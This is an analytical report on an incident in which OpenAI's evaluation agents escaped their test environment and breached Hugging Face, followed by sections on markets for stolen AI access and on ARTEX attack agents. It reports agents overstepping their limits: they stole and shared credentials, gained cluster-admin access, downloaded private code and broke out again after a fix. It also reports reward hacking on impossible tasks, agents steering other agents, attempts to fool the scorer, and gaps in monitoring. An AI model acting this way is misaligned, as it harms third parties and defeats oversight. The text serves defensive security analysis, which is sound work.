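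The agents also used leaked credentials for other companies' services. A public archive of pasted text contained a login for a storage account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. From 9 to 13 July, the agents kept attack files and stolen credentials in that account. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services. The agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read data from the other two.

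The agents needed no credential for one of the machines they used, because a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing, had put an application online without a login. The agents took control of the container (the isolated space in which the application ran) and worked from there. Modal confirmed that the agents did not breach its platform or the isolation between its customers.

### From a data-processing worker to the clusters

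When somebody uploads a dataset, one of Hugging Face's worker machines opens it so the site can display the first rows. On 11 July an agent published a dataset that made a worker return its environment variables, which contained production credentials. The agent did not have to run a command on the worker. Twenty-six minutes later the credentials were available to every agent that read the shared messages.

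Like the workflows that hackerbot-claw attacked, the worker processed input from outsiders while it had access to its owner's secrets. It needed some access to storage to open customers' files, but Hugging Face could have kept other credentials out of the process that reads the files.

OpenAI's records give the following sequence:

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | Shared the 14 leaked user tokens |
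| 11 July, 04:38 | Read a worker's environment variables |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran a first command on a worker |
| 11 July, 20:18 | Took a key to Hugging Face's private network |
| 12 July, around midnight | Listed the company's clusters with a stolen access-management credential |
| 12 July, 16:18 | Collected database, messaging and cloud credentials from workers in four regions |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded private source code |

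Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a cluster of machines. Each program in a cluster can have its own identity and permissions. The identity on one compromised worker had permission to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the company's clusters. An agent used that secret to list about 54 clusters and other destinations.

OpenAI describes the resulting access to one cluster as both "administrator-equivalent" and read-only, which is hard to reconcile. The agents could clearly make changes in two other connected clusters, where they started programs with control over the underlying machines. They went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The AWS intruder in Sysdig's analysis was much faster, but could use permissions the victim had already granted,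 whereas the agents also had to find new flaws.

According to ZenML, a software company that summarised Hugging Face's account, a single secret gave such wide access because Hugging Face had created one credential for its access tool, given it the highest Kubernetes permissions, and used it for multiple clusters. The security company Anzenna lists this credential among the weaknesses that Hugging Face named, and thinks a competent human tester would have recognised all of them.

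Each company had shared one credential too widely. OpenAI's gave little access by itself, so the agents had to exploit a flaw to gain more. Hugging Face's already had administrator rights, so the agents only had to find it. A separate credential for each cluster, with only the permissions the tool needed, would have confined the agents to one cluster at this step.

In the clusters, the agents found a database password, keys to cloud accounts, tokens for the company's messaging system and dozens of keys to other companies' services. They also found a signing key that Hugging Face used to certify identity tokens, which let them make valid tokens themselves. They used one of these to download a private 731-megabyte file. After such a theft, the owner has to replace the signing key, because revoking individual tokens doesn't stop the thief from making new ones.

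The agents ran code on 41 production workers in total. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from its logs for 9 to 13 July, according to The Hacker News, and estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. The number of actions is a poor measure of the harm because investigators had to separate real effects from decoy activity, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and several agents repeated attacks that others had already carried out.

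### A worker credential with narrow permissions

One attempt to go from a worker to the rest of a cluster failed. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a worker and obtained the machine's temporary credentials. Kubernetes accepted them and let the agent read information about that machine and the program on it. It refused the agent's requests for a wider list of what was in the cluster and then for the cluster's stored secrets.

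This is how least privilege should work, and the limit held even though the agent had full use of a valid credential. But it applied only to that credential, and the research model's agents used a different identity, also present on a worker, which had permission to read the access tool's secret. A company that wants to know what an intruder could reach from a compromised machine has to check every identity the machine can use, because an intruder will eventually try the one with the broadest permissions.

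SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials in response to the breach. Least privilege would have helped more, because the agents kept control of the workers and could request new credentials.

### A draft change that started the build pipeline

Hugging Face's private code repositories accepted connections only from its internal network. The agents used the stolen network key to enrol the machine they had taken over at Modal as if it belonged to Hugging Face, then downloaded four private repositories. Requiring a person to approve each new machine would probably have stopped them.

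Another stolen key belonged to an application that Hugging Face used to work with its code on GitHub. ZenML reports that the key allowed changes to files and pull requests. On 13 July the agents used it to alter a private repository and open a draft pull request. This automatically started a build workflow, which ran the agents' code and sent a signal to an outside address.

The draft pull request closed and its branch disappeared without a merge, a release or a deployment, but the agents' code had already run. GitHub's default protections against strangers would not have helped, because the pull request came from an application with write access. Hugging Face could have required a person to approve the run, or blocked the signal by letting the runner connect only to approved addresses.

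OpenAI does not report that the workflow exposed any secrets, and Hugging Face found its published packages and container images clean. Unlike the intruder at Trivy in March, the agents apparently did not try to publish anything through the pipeline, though with write access to a private repository they might have been able to.

### The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this as one of several periods when the company missed signs or did not act on them. Automated monitoring raised the later alerts.

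On 27 June a security tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. Agents had created their administrator accounts in Artifactory the evening before, so checking the service's accounts would probably have revealed the break-in eight days before OpenAI found it.

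Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had full control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flawed functions they knew of and reported the main flaw to JFrog. Incident response leaders still did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC.

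OpenAI's monitoring did not alert OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, with a system that uses language models to sort through security signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that Hugging Face's tools had produced alerts during the attack but had not connected them or raised their priority, so nobody recognised the full extent of the attack in time. The intrusion also took place largely over a weekend.

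Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its investigators first gave the logs to commercial AI models, which refused to analyse them because they contained real attack code. The investigators then ran an open-weight model on the company's own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

The alert of 19 July concerned other agents, which ran on a different unreleased model. They had found the Artifactory signing key that earlier agents stole on 13 July and left in a readable part of the service. OpenAI had not replaced the key, so it still produced valid administrator tokens. At 12:03 UTC the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from identities linked to Artifactory. By 14:43 the agents were reading 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began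 stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

These later actions led OpenAI to the breach of Hugging Face, though they were not part of it. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored at Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, two of which it had already replaced while responding to its own breach. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this discovery as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

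### Why the agents looked elsewhere for answers

OpenAI and Hugging Face both believe that the agents were trying to cheat on their exercises. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent broke in to try to cheat the evaluation. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions. The data they took included private files of CyberGym, a related set of security exercises.

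Many of the exercises may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, in its internal tests. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among these 198, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion if it let them reason for longer. Unsolved tasks may therefore have been discussed more partly because agents spent longer on them, since an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to keep looking around.

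Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not read. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site did not allow. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The team that trained ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency, saw no clear trend, so OpenAI has better evidence that its model learned the behaviour from rewards.

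METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote it with a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They put more weight on the program that scored the exercises. According to Shivam's summary in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, they found that many agents thought their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to make the scorer accept a false solution. The attack on Hugging Face then became part of that research, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

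The agents' aim affects what would prevent a repeat. If they were only looking for solutions, test designers could keep the solutions offline and say so. That would do much less to deter agents that were trying to learn how the scorer worked. The two aims can coexist, and with so many agents, some probably pursued one and some the other.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 shared messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments in the periods when it was active. The investigators read the records of a sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. An agent could therefore join the attack because another agent had asked it to, and OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes. This resembles prompt injection, except that the instructions came from the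 company's own agents rather than from an outsider.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously working out what it could do. That may explain why the agents left public models and datasets alone. Their caution did not save Hugging Face much work, because a company has to replace a stolen credential regardless of why it was stolen.

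### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction and the outside inquiry

After the incident OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the brief general instructions that it uses in research with the instructions and tooling of Codex, its coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. With the Codex version, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of what it had been, a reduction of about a hundredfold. (In another passage OpenAI credits the tooling of ChatGPT.)

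This is a large effect, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself and calls them preliminary. It does not publish the original rate, the number of attempts or the conditions under which the reduction was smaller. A hundredfold reduction may also leave too many incidents when agents share what they find. If 10 per cent of agents would originally have broken into another system, the reduction would lower that to 0.1 per cent, or about one of the 1,200 agents. That agent could still post a stolen credential for the others to use.

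The finding also applies mainly to customers' agents, because OpenAI deliberately leaves its product safeguards out of tests like ExploitGym. Agents under test will therefore remain the least restrained by instructions, so they need stronger limits on their network access and credentials.

METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved and worked together, and did not set out to check this result. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their account gives reasons to doubt that a safeguard that works on one agent at a time would work on a group, since agents persuaded others to help and some gave up their own chance of success for the sake of the rest.

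OpenAI describes the breach as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her percentage is an impression rather than a measurement. But the events of May count against calling the scenario an outlier. Agents left notes and used strangers' tokens during ordinary training that month, in one case because they lacked a file about proteins.

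The outside inquiry had serious limits. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the inquiry's terms and let the three investigators into its offices for only a few days. They had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, which he called "very credulous". The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them.

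This makes it hard to tell, for example, how far the agents hid what they were doing. OpenAI found that they tried to alter records to fool the automated scorer, but found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The Indian Express reports that METR found the agents tried to keep their plans secret. Both findings could be true if the agents were hiding their plans from the scorer, but a model that readily accepts an agent's explanation of its own conduct is a weak check on this.

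### Changes to access and networks

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and at first cut off all outgoing connections from its test environments. It deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and later removed Artifactory from those environments. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

OpenAI's longer-term plan mostly concerns networks. Research systems may connect only to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk runs are not allowed any route to the internet, direct or through another service, although some may use a service that holds saved copies of web pages. Each high-risk run must work inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one. Two independent sets of network rules surround the virtual machine, and the company is adding controls to stop a run from changing them.

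The plan also changes who can stop a test. OpenAI is extending a monitoring system in which models read agents' reasoning and actions and notify staff of anything suspicious, if possible within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. That rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an incident is easier to catch when its details are already known, so this is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new one.

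The plan covers credentials in less detail. OpenAI calls least privilege vital and promises closer monitoring of identities, but it does not say whether each run will now have its own credential or how long that credential will last. Removing Artifactory solves the problem only for that service, and any other service that many runs share could have the same weakness.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on which programs may start in its clusters, and changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

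OpenAI's repair in early July is a reason for caution about the new measures. The company removed the shared credential and blocked the flaws it knew of, but the agents escaped again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The new plan relies on several independent barriers, so one undiscovered flaw should matter less. However, OpenAI's report contains no test of whether agents as capable as these can get past those barriers. When the company published the report on 26 August, it was still developing the automated testing meant to find such flaws and the tools for halting evaluations across the company.

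## The market for stolen access to AI models

OpenAI's test agents used strangers' leaked tokens to get into other companies' systems. In LLMjacking, thieves use similar credentials to run AI models, and some resell the access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMjacking*, published on 2 November 2026, describes this trade using cases that Google's Mandiant business handled that year. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases.

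### From a stolen key to a paying subscriber

Google found that one group now breaks into companies' accounts while another runs what Google calls an LLM Mixer, a service that pools access stolen from several victims and resells it. According to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*, a subscriber pays the mixer and sends it a request, which the mixer forwards to the model with a stolen key before passing back the answer. The model provider sees an ordinary request from the victim and adds it to the victim's bill.

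The first group usually gets in with a stolen cloud credential. A group that Google calls UNC6993 used a badly configured service account key. Help Net Security reports that it also ran a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users, where visitors pasted in data containing an active access token. Such a token shows that its owner has already logged in, so the thieves didn't need a password or a second login check. According to a passage of Google's report quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, UNC6993 then tried to create more keys and turn on more AI services, and ran up over $100,000 in charges. TechRadar adds that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but it quotes nothing from Google that supports this. A program that only sends requests to a model doesn't need to create keys or turn on services, so narrower permissions could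 have blocked both.

Resale can begin as soon as the access works. In May 2026 a thief had a long-lived access key that could not use the victim's AI models, so the thief obtained temporary credentials, gained wider permissions and completed the steps the cloud provider required for model access. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, until the service began limiting them. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, believes many of these came from customers whose requests the thief was routing through the account. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, though one person's script could also produce that pattern. The thief also kept sending small requests to check that the service was available, which makes more sense for somebody with customers.

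### What a $60 subscription suggests

Jet Night, one of the mixers, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. One thief who supplied it made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, running up nearly $1 million in charges for the victim. To pay for that usage itself, Jet Night would have needed a month's fees from about 16,000 subscribers.

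The victim's charges probably built up over more than those eight hours. Help Net Security's wording suggests that the victim lost the whole sum in that time, which would mean nearly $2 a call, but Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* gives the calls and the charges separately. Google's summary mentions days that cost over $100,000 and totals of $1 million, and Google would probably have mentioned a million-dollar day if there had been one.

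A low price doesn't prove theft. A reseller could buy one $200 subscription and share it among four customers at $60 each, although the limits on such plans would make it hard to offer unlimited use. Resellers can also use free credits. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that charges 5 to 15 per cent of the official price for Anthropic's models. The service openly says it pools accounts with bonus credits, such as $100 from AWS. At those prices, it would earn $5 to $15 from each $100 of credit, for little more than the work of opening an account.

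Google linked a thief's stolen keys to Jet Night, which is stronger evidence against the service than its price. Jet Night has also used the messaging app Telegram to announce several outages, which probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

Other sellers get their access from servers that owners have left open to the internet. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that found such servers, checked which ones worked and sold access to them. Cohen and Fogel's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, but this figure doesn't show how many companies were robbed. Techzine reports the prices at silver.inc, the campaign's marketplace. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, gives the largest discounts.

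| Seller | Price | Source of the access |
|---|---|---|
| Jet Night | About $60 a month, against $100 to $250 | Stolen keys, according to Google |
| silver.inc | 40 to 60 per cent below retail | Exposed AI servers |
| Poison Claude | 85 to 95 per cent below the official price | Free credits, by its own account |
| Sellers on underground markets | Up to 97 per cent off | Stolen credentials |

Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account. But the operator of a relay can read every prompt a buyer sends and may secretly substitute a cheaper model.

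According to ITmedia, Google found that the average price of an AI account on the underground forums it watches more than doubled in 2026, and that the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose sharply. Demand has probably grown faster than supply, unless sellers are offering more of the expensive accounts. Jamie Collier of Google told journalists that company accounts sell for high prices on these forums and personal ones for very little.

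### The theft of METR's key

METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, had one of its own keys stolen in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal AWS machine, controlled through a web dashboard that an AI had largely written. The dashboard was meant to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled that requirement, and for several days anyone on the internet could use the dashboard. METR (2026) suspects that the thief found the dashboard by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

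The thief asked one of the agents for its model provider key and the agent revealed it, so this was a steered agent. Over the next three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR does not say what the thief did with the models, so the access may or may not have been resold. The thief also added an SSH key to the machine so they could get back in, and if METR had only replaced the provider key there, they could have stolen the new one too.

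METR missed the theft partly because its own work uses so much computing. It estimates that it spent about $400,000 in credits on the OpenAI investigation alone. Its large tests also produce many spurious usage-limit errors, so staff had learned to expect them. Its internal dashboard did not show every user when the provider was limiting requests. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so staff received no bill that could have alerted them, and at the time METR had no way to put a spending limit on such a key.

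Staff eventually realised that the increase did not come from any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's machine. They revoked the researcher's access, stopped the machine and replaced every credential on it. METR and its security consultants found no sign that the thief had taken anything other than the one key.

METR has since clarified its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines and now reviews applications before researchers make them public. It has also reduced false alarms, set up monitoring for unusual key use and added spending alerts where it can. These alerts would be most useful if each project had its own key, because $29,000 a day stands out much more against one project's spending than against the whole organisation's.

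The stolen key gave access only to public models. METR keeps its keys to unreleased models, and to models without the usual safeguards, behind stricter barriers. In May, after a tip-off, METR saw attackers making heavy use of agents to probe its public systems. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR found no evidence that they reached any private data.

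### Who bought access in 2024, and who buys it now

Much of the early demand was for entertainment. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that about 95 per cent of the recorded prompts were role-play, most of it sexual. Some users lived in countries where providers had restricted access. One was apparently a student at a Russian university who used stolen AWS credentials for a degree project about a chatbot. Sysdig could read prompts only when thieves had not checked whether the prompts were being recorded, and more careful thieves may have used the models for other purposes.

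Permiso, another security company, found that none of the victims it was investigating had recorded prompts, so on 25 June 2024 it deliberately leaked one of its own AWS keys with prompt recording turned on. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that someone took the key within minutes, and Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes how it came to power a sexual role-play chat service. Use peaked in early August at about 75,000 successful calls in 48 hours, according to Wiz. AWS warned Permiso about the leak on the first day and restricted the key on 1 August, but SC Media reports that the restrictions did not cover Bedrock, the service the thieves were using. AWS added Bedrock to its standard restrictions for leaked keys that October.

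The thefts have grown since then, though perhaps less than the headlines suggest. The busiest period Sysdig reported in 2024 had 61,000 requests in three hours, or about 20,000 an hour. The thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 62,500 an hour, about three times as many, but two extreme cases are weak evidence about the average. Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a thief using the newest models could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Google's daily figure is similar but is based on charges victims incurred.

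Many buyers now want models for work. ITmedia reports that demand is strongest for commercial models such as Claude and Gemini and for coding agents such as Cursor and Devin. Crystal Morin of Sysdig says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that users have gone from doing college homework to building attack tools in about 24 months. However, the attack tool she cites ran on a model server that required no login, and Sysdig saw only tests of it.

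Another large group of buyers can't get the models directly. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 servers that pool AI accounts and help users in China get around providers' regional bans. The account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also use stolen credentials, so this is good evidence of demand but not of theft on the same scale.

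Team Cymru thinks some of these customers may be collecting a model's answers to train a cheaper one. It found 17 relays that sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received, which could be a sign of automated use. But coding agents could also produce this ratio, because they send long files and conversations with each request. Team Cymru could not read the traffic.

There appears to be no public count of victims. Collier says Google saw only a few cases at the start of 2026 and an ecosystem is now emerging, but he gives no numbers. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell security products or services. Mandiant's clients also had incidents serious enough to bring in outside investigators, so million-dollar bills are probably unusual. In an unverified post on Google's developer forum, *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a doctor building a medical app reports losing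 about $6,700 after a coding agent put a Gemini key in code that visitors' browsers download. Losses of that size may be much more common than million-dollar ones, but security companies seldom report them.

### How LLMjacking differs from cryptojacking

A cryptominer can cost its victim only as much as the machines it runs on. The GPU machine that an intruder briefly started in the AWS case of November 2025 cost $32.77 an hour, or about $786 a day. A thief would need about 127 of them to run up $100,000 a day. A thief making model calls does not need to start any machines, because the provider's hardware is already running. The loss from these calls depends on the victim's quota, the provider's rate limits and how soon somebody notices.

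A cryptocurrency miner leaves traces on the victim's machines because it takes up processor time and contacts mining servers, which is how Darktrace found one on a model gateway. Stolen model calls can go straight from the thief to the provider with a valid key, and AWS's logs leave out the prompts and answers by default, so the victim may see only a rise in spending. John Hultquist of Google says in the Financial Times report that thieves have a particularly good chance of going unnoticed now, while companies are still working out how much AI they will use. Morin adds that a thief who uses little may never stand out. A reseller with hundreds of subscribers can't easily keep usage low, so resale makes the theft easier to notice as well as more profitable.

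Miners can sell their coins on an open market, while resellers have to find customers and keep them through each outage. Model use that costs a victim $1 million would bring a reseller $400,000 to $600,000 at silver.inc's prices, but only $30,000 at 97 per cent off, and the reseller may have to share the money with whoever stole the key. Thieves can also use the models in their own attacks. Hultquist argues that this gives them a financial advantage, because their victims pay full price for the same AI tools to defend themselves.

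## ARTEX and other agents that harvest keys

In October 2026 Amazon recorded thieves whose AI agents stole model keys and then ran on those keys while searching for more. These thieves could operate without customers, unlike those who resell stolen access to AI models. The agents worked through ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October, after reports that attackers were using it on organisations without their permission.

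### How ARTEX divides an attack

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator chooses an outside one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The FBI found that attackers mostly use Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These are cheap and fairly capable, and they did not visibly resist requests presented as penetration testing.

The operator first names a target and sets the limits of the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* summarises Microsoft's description of the next steps. A model breaks the operator's aim into checkable goals. A planner agent and several worker agents then plan and carry out the attack, and a reporter agent gives the operator a report of what worked and how to repeat it. The workers use ordinary security tools, for instance to scan a network or map a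 website, and the operator can add other tools.

If an operator asks for access to a company's cloud account, the planner might have one worker list the company's public servers and another search public code for leaked keys. If the second worker finds a key, the planner can assign a third to test what the key gives access to. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* contrasts this with older testing tools, which run predefined scans or commands regardless of what they find. The operator can watch the work on a web page called the console and step in at any point.

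According to Microsoft, ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, but it saves labour, so a small group can attack many organisations at once. The FBI considers it particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, which a human attacker might not bother to examine.

ARTEX kept spreading after its withdrawal because anyone with a copy can publish it again. By 24 November the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes attackers using one variant, AntiFox, with stolen AWS credentials to look through victims' permissions, databases and storage. The attackers ran their own copies, so these were directed agents, despite the word "hijacked" in the headline. Microsoft has also seen state-linked groups using ARTEX, four of them Chinese and two North Korean.

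### Stolen keys that paid for further theft

In the most prominent campaign that Amazon recorded, agents looked for AI applications left open to the internet. They took the model keys stored there, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the model requests for further searches were then charged to the pooled keys.

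The agents prioritized model gateways because one gateway may hold keys to several providers. They also attacked tools for building AI applications, such as Dify and Langflow. According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, their methods included trying default administrator passwords, taking over unfinished installations and reading exposed configuration files. They also used known flaws. One of these, in Langflow, already had a fix, and a US government agency had listed it in May 2025 as one that attackers were exploiting. Ordinary maintenance would have blocked most of these methods.

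Owners who leave an AI server exposed have little time to fix the mistake. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) gives results from Amazon's decoy servers. In 2026, the median time before someone tried an AI exploit on a new decoy was 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours in 2024, and the fastest attempt came after 87 seconds. Attempts to use known flaws in common AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. A few busy agents could account for much of that rise, so it doesn't show how many attackers there were or how often they succeeded.

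The operators gave their agents a fixed order of countries to work through and told them to attack companies' live sites before individuals' own projects. The agents had to test each credential they stole and rate it according to the access it gave. The operators also barred them from targeting government websites or anything in mainland China, and required them to send all their traffic through proxies.

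The main benefit of stolen keys may be that they let agents use expensive models under a victim's name, more than the money they save. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, the security company Check Point reports that ARTEX agents run large-scale attacks for a few hundred dollars, which most criminals could pay themselves. If the provider notices the abuse and blocks the victim's account, the agents can switch to another key in the pool.

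A second group funded itself in a similar way from 9 to 19 November, according to the security company CloudSEK. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* reports that the attackers got in through React2Shell, a flaw, public since December 2025, in a popular toolkit for building websites. They used AI to find targets, check the stolen credentials and rank them by likely resale value. They also used stolen AI accounts to help extend the campaign and stolen cloud accounts to pay for more scanning servers.

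The group took far more than it needed to run its agents. Fewer than 6 per cent of the stolen credentials were for AI services. Another 7,777 were for cloud platforms, and 166 were for GitHub, GitLab or npm, any of which might have given access to a build pipeline. CloudSEK recovered the attackers' log of stolen data, which is better evidence than an agent's description of what it stole. TechRadar gives no figure for how many of the credentials still worked.

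### How Amazon came to read the agents' notes

Amazon had set up some of the decoys in its MadPot network to look like popular services for using language models. Moses reports on AWS's security blog that from 3 October to 5 November these decoys captured requests containing the ARTEX agents' operating memory.

A language model does not remember earlier requests, so the program running an agent has to resend the relevant instructions and notes each time. If an agent starts sending its own model requests through a gateway it has just found, whoever runs the gateway receives those instructions and notes. The agents had probably mistaken Amazon's decoys for real model services they could use for free.

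The notes listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not verify all the outcomes in them. A target may appear because an agent broke in, tried and failed, or only planned an attack. Check Point gained access to the databases of ten badly protected ARTEX installations and found that the agents sometimes hallucinated successes. An agent that used one of Amazon's decoys had presumably also recorded it, wrongly, as a working model service. Amazon therefore advised the named organisations to investigate, without claiming that all of them had lost data.

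The notes are better evidence of what the operators wanted, because an instruction shows what someone asked for even if the agent failed to do it. Amazon has moderate confidence that several separate groups linked to China ran the campaigns. The prompts were in simplified Chinese, the systems used Chinese time zones, and the tools and targets were consistent with such groups. Most of this evidence would fit ordinary criminals in China equally well, so it does not show that a government was involved.

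Cybernews writes that Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November, but Moses gives that date only as the end of the period in which the decoys captured requests, so the agents may have continued elsewhere.

### The FBI alert and the ConnectWise tenants

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, against industries from banking to defence. Some had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công* traces this figure to Microsoft, and Cybernews notes that the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. The alert therefore adds little independent support for the figure. The figure also applies to only some of the intrusions, and the typical time may be much longer. The AWS intruder of November 2025 got an administrator's key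 in eight minutes, but that time is counted from after the intruder had stolen a valid key, whereas the FBI's figure includes the time taken to find a way in.

The FBI also reported more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles open to the internet. McCarthy and Ramati explain that ARTEX originally exposed its console by default, often with a default password, and that many operators never changed these settings, a mistake many of their victims also made.

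The source of the FBI's number is unclear. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* relays a news report crediting Censys, an internet-scanning company, but Censys had counted 1,465 consoles. Check Point is a more likely source, since it found 1,608 open consoles among 2,557 systems that had hosted one. About 650 of the consoles Censys found were in two blocks of identically configured machines, so there may be far fewer separate operators, and some of them may be legitimate testers. But neither company could count consoles hidden behind a firewall.

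The alert's largest case involved ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Microsoft blames the attack on Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The intruders compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, and some of those customers were connected to many other organisations.

Two accounts of the same alert differ on whether the intruders got into the downstream tenants. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2250 downstream tenants", while Kiến Thức describes unauthorised attempts to log in to that many. "Enabled access" could mean that the intruders entered all of these tenants or only that they had a way to try, and attempted logins can fail. The figure is therefore safer to read as the number of tenants at risk than as the number breached. Some attempts probably worked, since Microsoft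 described a large-scale compromise of tenants. The FBI advised organisations connected to the backup service to check their logs from at least 1 October.

### Tokens that opened too much

Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators* (2026) warns that programs like ARTEX have become effective against exposed systems. One incident the company investigated depended on a single token. Columbus Post reports that attackers obtained the token in connection with a compromised build pipeline, but does not say whose. The token worked across a whole Cloudflare account, from any IP address, with no limit on the number of requests.

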